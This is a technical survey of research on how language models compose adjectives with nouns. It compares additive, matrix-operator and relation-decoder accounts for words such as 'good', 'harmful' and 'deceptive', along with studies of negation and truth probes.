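Philosophers also disagree about whether "good" has a use that needs no standard of this kind. Geach and, later, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nothing is just plain good. This would be a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on how good their consequences are. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, tried to repair a weakness in the argument, and Byrne (2016) replied to them in *Might anything be plain good?*. Geach admitted that "good man" and "good human act" are harder to explain than "good knife". Researchers can build a word list without settling the dispute, but the list should separate moral uses such as "good man" from uses such as "good knife", in case the model treats them differently.

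### The four test words

"Good" is the best candidate for a modifier that takes its standard from the noun. The standard is clearest when the noun names a job or a tool. Geach argued that anyone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't fully know what "good hygrometer" means. He thought other nouns, such as "event", give no standard, since Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him. "Pebble" is a milder case, since a good pebble might be good for skimming or for decorating a pot. A test of "good" should mostly use nouns with a clear function and put nouns like "pebble" in a separate group.

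"Fair" has several meanings. A fair trial treats the defendant justly, and a fair price is just to both buyer and seller. In these uses "fair" is better treated as a relation, because it describes how something treats two or more parties. In other uses it has nothing to do with justice: fair weather is clear, fair hair is light, and a fair attempt is middling. A single matrix fitted to all of these would have to select the meaning of "fair" based on the noun before applying it.

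"Harmful" leaves out the victim. Chocolate is harmful to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people. Once the victim is fixed, "harmful" behaves much like "electronic": a harmful chemical that is also a commodity is a harmful commodity. "Good" doesn't work like this, because a good burglar who is also a father needn't be a good father. So "harmful" is better understood as a relation between a cause and a victim. (Nouns for people's roles are an exception, since a teacher who harms pupils by teaching badly may be a harmless violinist.)

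This complicates the contrast between the harmful chemical and the harmful rumour. Perhaps "harmful" means "damages someone or something" in both phrases, and the nouns suggest different victims and kinds of damage. The displacements would still differ, and a matrix might still predict them, but the difference would come from what the model has learned about chemicals and rumours. Naming the victim would help to separate the two explanations. In a left-to-right model, the victim can affect the noun's hidden state only if it comes before the noun, as in "The town worried about its fish. The harmful chemical…".

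A deceptive salesman tries to make a customer believe something false, so the phrase involves an agent, an audience and a false belief. A deceptive calm has no agent, but someone may still wrongly believe that the storm is over. "Deceptive" is therefore also better treated as a relation, with the agent optional. In some phrases it comes close to "fake". A calm sea can be deceptive and still be calm, but a problem of deceptive simplicity may not be simple at all. The list should separate people who deceive, messages that mislead and appearances that nobody arranged. A direction learned from all three could respond to any misleading appearance, which would make it less useful for catching a model that deceives on purpose.

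### Comparison words

Silk's practical sign that a word is evaluative is that it fits naturally after "find". "I find the price fair" is fine, but "I find the lock electronic" isn't. "I find this solvent harmful" sounds a little odd, presumably because toxicologists can largely settle whether it is. "Harmful" is therefore partly factual, so results for it may not carry over to "good".

Each evaluative word needs comparison words from all the classes. Without an intersective control such as "electronic", a researcher could mistake the general effect of putting any adjective before a noun for an operator specific to "harmful". "Fake" and "large" help test whether the method can detect an adjective's dependence on the noun. If it finds no dependence even for "fake", it probably isn't sensitive enough, and finding a single direction for "good" would mean little. *Is analogy enough to draw novel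 adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) notes that most earlier computational work on adjective-noun composition, including Baroni and Zamparelli's, doesn't discuss privative adjectives.

But the classes describe English, and models may not follow them. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested four models that read text in both directions, unlike most current ones. In these models, an adjective's hidden state can depend on the noun after it. They compared sentences that differed only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". The adjective's hidden state varied least between nouns for intersective words like "French", and considerably more for words like "skilled" and words like "alleged". When they changed "Robert" to "Phil" instead, the difference between the classes disappeared.

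They also trained linear probes to predict the adjective's final hidden state, with and without information about the noun. In one model, including the noun information raised the cosine similarity by 0.09 for the class that includes "skilled" and by 0.05 for intersective words. In the other three models, it raised the similarity for the "skilled" class by at most 0.02.

The nouns' hidden states matter more for fitting maps, and there the adjective classes didn't differ as expected. Goodale and Mascarenhas predicted that words like "fake" and "alleged" would change the nouns in the most varied ways. In one model they found little difference between classes, and in another the intersective adjectives had the most varied effects. They suggest stereotypes may be responsible, since a communist accountant and a capitalist accountant bring different people to mind. *Montague semantics and modifier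 consistency measurement in neural language models* (Carvalho, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used 122 adjectives but only 12 nouns, and found no statistically significant difference between the classes in embeddings of whole phrases. The controls should therefore include several intersective adjectives, preferably with few associations, to show how much the displacement varies when the adjective's meaning supposedly stays the same.

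Asking the model whether an inference holds isn't a reliable check either. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested inferences such as whether "runner set a new record" implies "runner set a record". LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 78 out of 100, but the version trained to follow instructions scored only 18. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states did better than chance throughout, and usually did best in the middle layers. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the distinction is missing from the hidden states.

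### Nouns

Goodale and Mascarenhas used only professions, because every adjective on their list made sense with them, whereas "a skilled crate" is odd. But a list made up only of professions would be too narrow for "harmful". If all the nouns were solvents and pesticides, "harmful" would change them in much the same way, and addition would fit well even if the true rule were an operator. The nouns have to cover both concrete and social kinds, although no adjective list will suit them all. One solution is to use overlapping groups:

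| Kind of noun | Examples | Evaluative words | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | toy, gadget, scanner | good, harmful | electronic, large, fake |
| Substances | powder, dye, drug | good, harmful | fake |
| Messages | letter, advert, report | good, fair, harmful, deceptive | electronic, fake |
| People in roles | teacher, dealer, guide | good, fair, deceptive | skilful, alleged, fake |
| Procedures | election, contest, trial | good, fair | fake |

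"Good" and "fake" can describe nouns in every group, so they can show whether one group behaves differently from the rest regardless of the qualifier. "Harmful" should be compared with "electronic" only on nouns that both words can describe.

The nouns should also start from similar levels of harm. "Harmful poison" is nearly redundant, so "harmful" may barely move "poison". If the social nouns are "libel" and "slur" while the physical ones are "powder" and "dye", the social displacements could be shorter just because "libel" and "slur" already imply harm, which would look like a difference between social and physical harm. Human ratings of how harmful the plain nouns are would help to balance the groups.

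Frequency can cause a similar error. Suppose "harmful" often comes before the chemical nouns in the training text but rarely before the social ones. The model might have learned specific facts about the familiar phrases but only general information about the others. The displacements of the two groups would then differ because of familiarity, and a matrix could learn to tell the groups apart. Both the noun and the whole phrase should therefore be about equally common across groups. Unseen phrases are also useful. Ross and colleagues found that 180 of their 798 phrases never occurred in C4, a large collection of web text. Most of the models they tested handled these phrases about as well as the common ones, so a map that worked only for common phrases would leave out part of what those models can do.

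"Fair" can mean just or, of weather, sunny, and each sense needs its own fit. Fitting them together could make "fair" look like an operator only because the matrix needs extra dimensions to separate the two senses. It could also make "fair" look like a single direction if most of the phrases concerned justice, because the average would look sensible and the weather phrases would be mistaken for noise.

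Fixed expressions should be left out. Rind and Tillinghast observe that "red" contributes no more to the meaning of the idiom "red herring" than "her" and "ring" do. The same applies to "fair game" and "good faith". Dhar and colleagues tested models on compounds that pose a similar problem, such as "turncoat", which, unlike "trenchcoat", doesn't name a kind of coat. The displacement for an idiom reflects a meaning the model has memorised, and a flexible enough matrix will fit it as if the adjective had caused it.

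### Held-out nouns from unseen kinds

A test on held-out nouns is too easy if they closely resemble the nouns used for fitting. For example, the straight line that best fits the squares of 1, 2 and 3 is 4x − 10/3. At 2.5 it gives about 6.7, close to the true value of 6.25, but at 10 it gives about 37 instead of 100. Similarly, a map for "harmful" fitted on "pesticide" and tested on "herbicide" may predict well even if the model's real rule is not linear, or if the map only captures the fact that similar nouns have similar displacements.

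A simple baseline helps to detect the second possibility. Ross and colleagues predicted people's judgements of a phrase by averaging their judgements of common phrases made from similar words, and found that the larger models beat this baseline. The equivalent for hidden states would be to predict that each held-out noun has the same displacement as the most similar noun in the fitting set. If a matrix can't beat this, its accuracy isn't evidence that it captures a general rule.

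Holding out a whole kind of noun, such as every message, is a stricter test, but a failure can mean either that the rule isn't linear or that the fitting nouns didn't cover enough of it. In the four-place example, physical nouns provide no evidence that "harmful" also copies the social value into damage to standing, so a matrix fitted only on them would fail on "rumour" even though the true rule is exactly linear. Nouns that belong to two kinds reduce this problem. "Letter" is both an object and a message, so keeping it in the fitting set provides some evidence about messages while "rumour" and "advert" are still held out.

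## Fitting a map for a qualifier from example phrases

Once the nouns and qualifiers are chosen, a researcher can fit a separate map for each qualifier. The researcher collects one vector, h, for each noun alone and another for the same noun with the qualifier, then holds out some of the nouns. The next step is to use the remaining nouns to find the matrix W and constant b that bring Wh + b closest to the phrase vectors, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The researcher then predicts the phrase vectors for the held-out nouns and compares the errors with those of two simpler methods. One is addition, and the other uses the bare noun's vector as the prediction, which assumes that the qualifier does nothing. The bare noun is harder to beat than it sounds because a phrase like "harmful chemical" keeps most of the noun's meaning.

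The four-place example shows how the second step can go wrong. Suppose we fit W without a constant, using only two nouns, "chemical" at (2, 0, 0, 0) and "rumour" at (0, 2, 0, 0). Their phrases, (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 2), fix the first two columns of W as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Both nouns have zeros in their third and fourth places, so nothing fixes the other two columns, and most fitting methods fill them with zeros. For a held-out noun that already implies damage to health, at (1, 1, 3, 0), the right answer is (1, 1, 4, 1), but the fitted matrix gives (1, 1, 1, 1) because its third column of zeros removes the 3 that represented that damage.

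Fitting the displacement instead of the phrase avoids this. The same two nouns then determine two columns of W − I, and zeros in the other two mean "no change". The prediction is the noun plus (0, 0, 1, 1), which is correct.

### Thirty-six adjectives

Baroni and Zamparelli used this procedure in 2010 on vectors built from word counts. They counted how often each noun, adjective and phrase shared a sentence with each of 10,000 common words, using 2.8 billion words of English from web pages, Wikipedia and the British National Corpus. They compressed the 10,000 counts to 300 numbers, keeping the combinations of counts that varied most between words. They based the compression on single nouns and adjectives only, so that the phrases they meant to test couldn't influence it.

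The 36 adjectives included words for size and colour, "electronic", and evaluative words such as "good", "bad", "nice" and "excellent". Pairing them with 1,420 nouns gave 26,440 phrases that occurred in the text. The number of phrases per adjective ranged from 202 for "mental" to 1,337 for "new".

Each adjective's matrix has 300 × 300 entries, which is a lot to learn from a few hundred nouns. Baroni and Zamparelli therefore used partial least squares regression, which predicts phrase vectors from a smaller number of combinations of the 300 noun coordinates, chosen for how well they account for the phrase vectors. They used 50 combinations for every adjective, without tuning the number, so that even the rarest adjective had about four nouns per combination. For testing, they left out one phrase at a time and fitted the matrix on the adjective's other phrases.

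To score a prediction, they ranked about 41,000 nouns, adjectives and phrases by closeness to the predicted vector and recorded the rank of the true phrase. They treated all ranks beyond 1,000 as the same.

| Prediction | Rank reached by the best quarter of phrases | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective's matrix times noun | 17 | 170 |
| Adjective's vector plus noun | 27 | 257 |
| Bare noun | 72 | 448 |
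| Adjective and noun multiplied place by place | 279 | 1,000 or worse |
| One map shared by all adjectives | 629 | 1,000 or worse |

The matrices still beat addition when every adjective had the same number of test phrases. But for 27% of phrases, the true vector was not among the 1,000 items closest to the matrix's prediction.

Some of these misses may be due to errors in the counts. The counted vector for "young photo" was closest to "important song", while the predicted one was closest to "young image", which makes more sense. Results were generally worse for rare phrases, whose counts are less reliable. Other misses are harder to attribute to the counts. The counted vector for "good complaint" was closest to "current complaint", but the predicted one was closest to "good beginning", so the prediction seems to have preserved the meaning of "good" but lost that of "complaint". The five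 adjectives with the best median ranks were "new" (34), "great", "American", "large" and "different", all very common.

Baroni and Zamparelli also tested whether similar adjectives have similar matrices. They used a program to sort 19 adjectives from four classes (colour, time, size and positive evaluation) into four groups, and measured purity, the share of words that belong to the largest class in their group. Purity was 73.7% for the matrices (14 of 19 words) and 68.4% for ordinary adjective vectors (13 of 19), with overlapping confidence intervals of 68.4–94.7% and 63.2–89.5%. Representing each adjective by the average vector of the phrases that contain it also gave 73.7%, so the matrices had no advantage over a single vector of that kind.

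The main result, 170 against 257, is stronger evidence, but the comparison was uneven. The matrix for "good" was fitted to hundreds of phrases containing "good", while addition simply used the vector for the word itself, with no fitting to phrases. The additive account allows any fixed vector, including the average displacement in those same phrases. Using that average would have been fairer and might have removed some of the matrices' lead.

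The figure of 50 combinations also doesn't show how many dimensions an adjective's effect needs. It limits the rank of W, but the effect is W − I, which has rank at least 250 when W has rank 50 in 300 dimensions. A study of rank should therefore fit displacements.

### One matrix per adjective, or one for all

Several rival models fit into the same scheme. Here a is the adjective's own vector and h is the noun's. Mitchell and Lapata's weighted addition is αa + βh, with the same two weights for every phrase. Their multiplicative model multiplies a and h entry by entry, which is the same as giving each adjective a diagonal matrix with the entries of a on its diagonal. Their third model, dilation, stretches the noun along the adjective's direction. Apart from overall length, it gives h + c(a·h)a, where c depends only on the adjective. This is the rank-one account, except that the adjective's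 vector has to serve as both u and w.

Guevara (2010), in *A Regression Model of Adjective-Noun Compositionality in Distributional Semantics*, fitted Aa + Bh, with one pair of matrices for all adjectives. This is the formula for matrix binding, so comparing this model with a model that has a separate matrix for each adjective tests matrix binding against the operator account.

Guevara compared the fitted map with addition, and the results were mixed. He fitted the map on 1,000 common phrases and tested it on 380. Its predictions were much closer to the true vectors, at an average distance of 0.87, against 1.49 for addition. But distance depends on length as well as direction, and the sum of two vectors is often longer than either, which can put addition's predictions further away. When Guevara scored predictions by how many near neighbours they shared with the true phrase, addition got 625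 points and the map 263, out of a possible 7,600.

In Baroni and Zamparelli's test, the shared map did worse than even the bare noun, but it was trained on only 36 adjectives. In *Intensionality was only alleged*, Boleda, Baroni and colleagues (2013) trained it on 10,000 phrases with many different adjectives, and tested all the models on 50 phrases for each of 32 adjectives.

| Model | Formula | Mean cosine with the true phrase |
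|---|---|---|
| One matrix per adjective | Wh | 0.60 |
| One shared map | Aa + Bh | 0.52 |
| Weighted addition | αa + βh | 0.48 |
| Dilation | h + c(a·h)a | 0.42 |
| Bare noun | h | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | a and h, place by place | 0.32 |

The gap between 0.60 and 0.52 is evidence that, in count vectors, adjectives differ in how they act on nouns and not only in what they add. It isn't conclusive, because the shared map computed each adjective's constant from the adjective's vector, while each separate matrix was fitted directly to its adjective's phrases. The low score for dilation doesn't rule out the rank-one account, since nobody fitted u and w freely.

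Boleda and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether "alleged", "former", "possible" and similar adjectives are harder to model than others. Half of their adjectives were of this kind, and the other half, matched for frequency, included "white", "ripe", "nasty" and "vile". Each model did equally well on both halves. An adjective moved a noun's vector further when the noun had many senses, presumably because the adjective picked out one of them. The phrase's vector also stayed closer to the noun's when the adjective named a typical attribute. For example, a ripe raspberry is more like other raspberries than a humongous one is.

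Boleda and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that counts of nearby words can't capture the difference. News reports, for example, use much the same words around "alleged murderer" as around "murderer". Whatever the reason, separate matrices beat addition by as much for the group containing "white" as for the group containing "alleged". So a matrix beating addition for "good" doesn't by itself show that "good" depends on its noun in Geach's sense. The advantage would have to be larger than for a control such as "electronic".

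Boleda and colleagues also had a linguist compare the neighbours of a phrase's count-based vector with those of its matrix-based vector, without knowing which was which. The linguist preferred the count-based neighbours 60% of the time for common phrases, but the matrix-based ones 59% of the time for rare phrases. For "nasty cough", the matrix gave "nasty cold" and the counts gave "medical attention". Rare phrases are less of a problem for researchers who work with language models, because they can run the model on any phrase and record its hidden states, so they also have less reason to blame a bad prediction on a bad target.

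*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) presents a more general theory, with adjectives as a special case. A word's grammatical role determines the shape of its array of numbers. Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices, and a transitive verb such as "likes" is a three-dimensional array that takes a subject and an object and returns a vector for the sentence. All sentence vectors are in the same space, so one can compare any two of them. The paper sets out the mathematics but does not learn the arrays from text.

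### Operators for photographs

*Attributes as Operators* (Nagarajan and Grauman, 2018) represented each visual attribute, such as "old" or "sliced", as a 300 × 300 matrix that acts on the word vector for an object, because an attribute like age looks different on a church than on a shoe. A separate network placed photographs in the same space. Training pulled a photograph of a sliced apple towards the product of the "sliced" matrix and the "apple" vector, and pushed it away from other matrix-vector products.

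The test used combinations that were absent from training. On photographs of everyday objects, the system named the right combination 11.4% of the time when it could choose from all combinations, old and new, against 5.7% for the best rival. When it could choose only from new combinations, it scored 12.0% and the best rival scored 14.8%. Nagarajan and Grauman consider the restricted test artificial. For example, "young" appeared in only one new combination, "young iguana", so a system that recognised iguanas and ignored their age would have been right every time.

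With basic training alone, the matrices scored only 2.1% on the first test, below the best rival, though on a second collection, of shoes, they beat the best rival by 13.1% to 9.4%. Most of the improvement on the first test came from an extra training goal that made both the attribute and the object identifiable from each product. Adding a goal that required the matrices for opposites to undo each other lowered the score slightly. Nagarajan and Grauman suggest that "ripe" may not be the visual inverse of "unripe". Similarly, the inverse of a map for "harmful" may not be the map for "harmless".

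They started every matrix at the identity, which made training more stable. As with fitting displacements, this has the advantage that the attribute leaves the object unchanged unless there is evidence in the data for a change.

### Transformer embeddings

In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar and colleagues tried similar formulas on transformers, fifteen years after Baroni and Zamparelli. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In their main test, they predicted the vectors of 8,956 compound words, such as "bookstore", from the vectors of each compound's two parts. Their methods included addition, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large matrix entries) and a small neural network.

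| Embedding model | Addition | Ridge regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.854 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.673 |

The scores are average cosines between the predicted and actual vectors. Ridge regression scored highest for all three models, and addition scored only a little lower. Nagar and colleagues conclude that a linear model describes the compounds well. Addition did as well on invented compounds such as "zoodough" as on real ones, so a compound doesn't need to appear in the training data for a model to represent it this way.

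Like Guevara's model, the ridge model uses one map for all compounds. It gives "book" no matrix of its own, so its success can't show that modifiers act as separate operators. Its scores may also be inflated, because the paper describes a separate test set for the neural network but not for the regression. For OpenAI's model, the regression has 6,144 inputs and only 8,956 compounds to learn from, so it can score much better on compounds it was fitted to than on new ones.

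Nagar and colleagues tested adjectives with nouns, but only with addition. They combined 25 adjectives for colours, materials, shapes and sizes, none of them evaluative, with 25 nouns such as "ball" and "watermelon". Addition scored 0.921, 0.893 and 0.703 for the three models.

A cosine is informative only when compared with the typical cosine for unrelated phrases. In BERT, an older transformer, addition scored 0.891 on the compounds, higher than in any of the newer models, but even unrelated compounds have similar vectors in BERT.

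Developers also usually train embedding models to give similar texts similar vectors, which may favour simple geometry, whereas chat models learn their hidden states mainly by predicting the next token. A map that works for one kind of vector may fail for the other, so researchers have to fit a map for "harmful" in a chat model on that model's own hidden states.

### How many nouns a map needs

Many models with about 8 billion parameters have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. If W − I has rank 8, it can be written with eight vectors u and eight vectors w. Together with the constant b, which adds another 4,096 numbers, that makes about 70,000 numbers in total.

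A few hundred nouns can't determine the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Imagine a three-dimensional space with two nouns, at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying a matrix by the first noun gives its first column, and multiplying it by the second gives its second column. Writing the two phrase vectors into these columns therefore gives a perfect fit, whatever the phrases are. The third column, which determines what happens to a noun at (0, 0, 1), can be anything.

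Likewise, some matrix fits 500 nouns in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, as long as no noun's vector is a linear combination of the others. If the phrases were shuffled, so that "chemical" went with "harmful rumour" and "rumour" with "harmful toy", another matrix would fit those pairs perfectly too. A perfect fit to the nouns used for fitting is therefore no evidence for an operator.

Restricting the rank solves only part of the problem. A rank-8 map uses eight numbers from each noun, the products w·h. But each w has 4,096 entries, so with only 500 nouns one can choose entries that give these products any values. The error on the fitting nouns therefore measures only how close the displacements lie to a flat eight-dimensional space, not whether the noun predicts where in that space its displacement will be. Shuffling the displacements among the nouns would not change the error.

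One remedy is to compress the noun vectors first, as Baroni and Zamparelli did. If 50 numbers describe each noun instead of 4,096, the eight vectors w have 400 entries in total instead of 32,768. About 200 nouns would be enough by Baroni and Zamparelli's rule of four nouns per input, though the compression could discard information that the effect of "harmful" depends on.

Another remedy is ridge regression on the displacements, which minimises

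Σ‖d − Mh − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

where d is a noun's displacement, M stands for W − I, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is very large, M shrinks to zero and b becomes the average displacement, which is the additive account. As λ gets smaller, the noun has more influence. The researcher picks the λ that predicts best on nouns outside the fitting set, and then tests the result on a further set of nouns. If the best λ turns out to be enormous, the data favour addition.

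When there are fewer nouns than dimensions, ridge regression predicts a new noun's displacement by adding the average displacement to a weighted mixture of the fitting nouns' departures from that average. The weights depend on how similar the new noun is to each fitting noun, so the prediction for "herbicide" depends mostly on "pesticide". This is a smoother version of copying the displacement of the most similar noun, so the copying baseline is a necessary comparison here too. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled phrases is another check, because the shuffled map should do no better than addition on held-out nouns. If it does better, information has leaked from the test set.

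It is also possible to avoid the shortage of examples by computing a map from the model's own derivatives.

### Negation

Some modifiers, such as "not", can't be represented by adding a fixed vector. Coecke and colleagues represent a false sentence as (1, 0) and a true one as (0, 1), and they set the matrix for "not" by hand so that it swaps the two entries. "Not" therefore moves a true sentence by (1, −1) and a false one by (−1, 1). If half the sentences are true, the average displacement is zero, so the best fixed vector to add is the zero vector.

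The operator for "not" is still very small. Its W − I has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so it has rank one. Every displacement therefore lies along the same line, in a direction that depends on the sentence. Coecke and colleagues apply the same matrix to a "likes" made of three parts "loves" and one part "hates". "Does not like" then becomes one part "loves" and three parts "hates", which leaves out people who are indifferent.

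Real models show signs of a similar pattern. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell true from false in simple statements about cities and countries. In two base models (models with no training after the initial text prediction), the probe gave false negated statements higher truth scores than true ones, on average by 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. The probe seems to have picked up whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". The hidden states did contain the answer, since other probes could read the truth of every negated statement. After both models were fine-tuned on example responses, the original probe gave true negated statements the higher average score.

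Bürger and colleagues had proposed an explanation for failures of this kind in 2024. On their account, truth involves a direction g that is the same for all statements and a direction s that reverses when a statement is negated. Leaving out constants, a true affirmative statement is at g + s and a false one at −g − s, while a true negated statement is at g − s and a false one at −g + s. A probe trained only on affirmative statements points roughly along g + s. If g and s are perpendicular and s is longer, this probe scores true negated statements lower than false ones, as happened in the base models.

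In the same formula, adding "not" to a true statement turns g + s into −g + s, a displacement of −2g. Adding it to a false statement gives a displacement of +2g. As in the hand-made matrix, the two displacements lie along one line in opposite directions, so they average to zero over equal numbers of true and false statements.

Negation could also have a constant part, which marks a sentence as negative whether or not it is true. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looks for such a part by comparing pairs like "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight" in four languages. The method applies the additive account to "not" by computing a single direction from the pairs, then adding it while the model is writing to insert a negation or subtracting it to remove one.

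A constant can't fully explain how a model determines what a negated phrase refers to. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which could be completed with "mammal". They point out that "not" can precede any concept, so the word alone doesn't indicate the answer. A model might first favour animals in general and then suppress the amphibians, or it might build a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly favours other animals.

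In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues found both mechanisms, and the second was more important. Attention first carries "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passes a combined representation to the end of the prompt. In more than 80% of the examples, this representation favoured words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The effect of "not" therefore depends on the concept and is more than a change of sign. They didn't fit a map from "gas" to "not gas", so it remains unknown whether a single matrix could describe the change.

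Their results also affect which layer to fit the map on. Six open models gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one for only 45 to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97% of positive ones. But adding "not" shifted the model towards the right answer in at least 95% of cases. Attention in later layers worked against the correct computation by promoting words merely associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling this attention raised accuracy to 64 to 69%. A map fitted on late layers could therefore capture these associations as well as the meaning of "not".

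One recent study does learn a separate operator for each modifier in a transformer. In January 2026, An and Du, in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers on commands such as "jump twice", which the model should turn into "jump jump". They then trained an operator for "twice" to predict the vector of the whole phrase, and called its average squared error the homomorphism error. (A homomorphism is a map that preserves structure, so that combining two things and then mapping them gives the same result as mapping them and then combining.)

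When An and Du inserted meaningless words into the training commands, the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer, unfamiliar commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Training the models to keep the error low improved their accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount.

This is weaker evidence for operators than it appears, because An and Du define the phrase vector as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the training experiment, the operator receives both vectors, so it can get a perfect score just by averaging them, whatever the transformer has learned about "twice". In their general definition, the operator receives only the vector for "jump", so the error measures how well "jump" predicts the hidden state of "twice". The reported errors are also averages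 over linear, bilinear and neural-network operators, so they don't show whether a matrix would have been enough. A stricter test would take the target from a single token whose hidden state can depend on both words, and would report the linear operator's error separately, alongside the error from addition.

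## Extracting linear maps from a transformer, and what they turn out to read

A transformer is an explicit calculation, so software can compute how much a small change to one hidden state would change a later one. These rates of change define a linear map. Eight examples are usually enough to estimate it, whereas regression on phrase pairs needs hundreds.

The main studies using this method examine relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, not qualifiers. The resulting maps are called relation decoders or linear relational embeddings. Early results seemed to show that a model had a separate operator for many of its relations, but later results suggest that the maps mostly read out information already in the hidden state.

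### Relations as matrices

Before transformers existed, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the vector for a person by the matrix for "aunt" should give a vector close to the one for that person's aunt.

Their simplest example uses the numbers 0 to 9, with addition that wraps around, so that 9 + 3 is 2. If the ten numbers are placed evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, the matrix for "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Each number moves in a different direction, and the ten displacements average to zero, so adding the same vector to every number could not have this effect.

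Paccanaro and Hinton's program learned the vectors and matrices together. After training on 70 of the 90 possible sums, it got all 90 right. It also learned two family trees with 24 people and 112 facts. When they withheld 12 facts, it got those right too, and it could name both of a boy's aunts even though neither fact was in the training data.

The program was free to put the concepts wherever the matrices would work, so its success shows that matrices can represent relations, but not that a model trained to predict text will arrange its hidden states this way. Paccanaro and Hinton also noted that a separate matrix for every relation needs a lot of numbers, so they suggested building the matrices from a smaller shared set.

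### Computing a decoder from rates of change

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for such maps in existing language models. A model given "Miles Davis plays the" continues with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final-layer state from which the model predicts the next word. The layers in between compute some complicated function F, with o = F(s).

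The Jacobian J of this function is a matrix of local rates of change. The entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th output number changes as the j-th input number changes. Close to a particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which is an affine map. With a single number instead of a vector, this is the tangent to a curve. For the function x², the tangents at 1, 2 and 3 have slopes 2, 4 and 6 and constants −1, −4 and −9. Averaging them gives the line 4x − 14/3. Like the line fitted directly to the squares of 1, 2 and 3, it is roughly right near those numbers and badly wrong far from them.

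Hernandez and colleagues averaged in the same way over eight subjects, each in a prompt that also contained the other seven as worked examples. Their decoder is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

where W is the average of the eight Jacobians and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The number β is a correction. When they compared W with the model's actual behaviour on four relations, it underestimated the change between subjects by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3. They think this happens because the model rescales its hidden states along the way. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, they set β to 2.25.

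The averaging is essential to the claim, because a matrix that works for one noun is no evidence of an operator, which has to work for other nouns too. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reports that a Jacobian can reproduce a model's output almost exactly for one input if the nonlinear parts are held at the values they take for that input. Similarly, if we write x² as x times x and hold the first x at 3, the result, 3x, is exactly right at 3, but at 10 it gives 30 instead of 100.

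### The 47 relations

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, 26 of them factual and the rest about common sense, language or social bias. They used only facts that the model got right. They measured faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word matched the model's.

Their causal test inverted the decoder. To make GPT-J give "guitar" as the instrument Miles Davis plays, they took the final state o′ that the model computes for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and solved for the change in Miles Davis's hidden state s that should produce it, Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o). They then added Δs to s and checked whether the model's top answer was now "guitar". In practice they used a low-rank approximate inverse, because a full inverse magnifies noise.

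| Relation in GPT-J | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Word to sentiment | 3 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 47 | | 0.59 | 0.81 |

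Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. For company chief executives, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6%, although GPT-J itself gave the right answers. The causal scores are somewhat inflated, because for each relation they chose the layer and rank that gave the best causal result. Adding only a constant vector to s did worse than the decoder, so they concluded that the matrix was necessary.

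They also tried the decoders on a model that was giving wrong answers. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J will usually repeat the false claim. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was correct only 2% of the time, but the decoder, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct answer on 54%.

Sentiment is the closest of the 47 relations to an evaluative qualifier. The decoder takes the hidden state of a word and predicts which of three sentiment labels the model will give it. Its faithfulness of 0.63 is above the 0.33 expected from guessing at random, but it varied a lot with the choice of examples (standard deviation 0.16). Always predicting the most common label might have done nearly as well.

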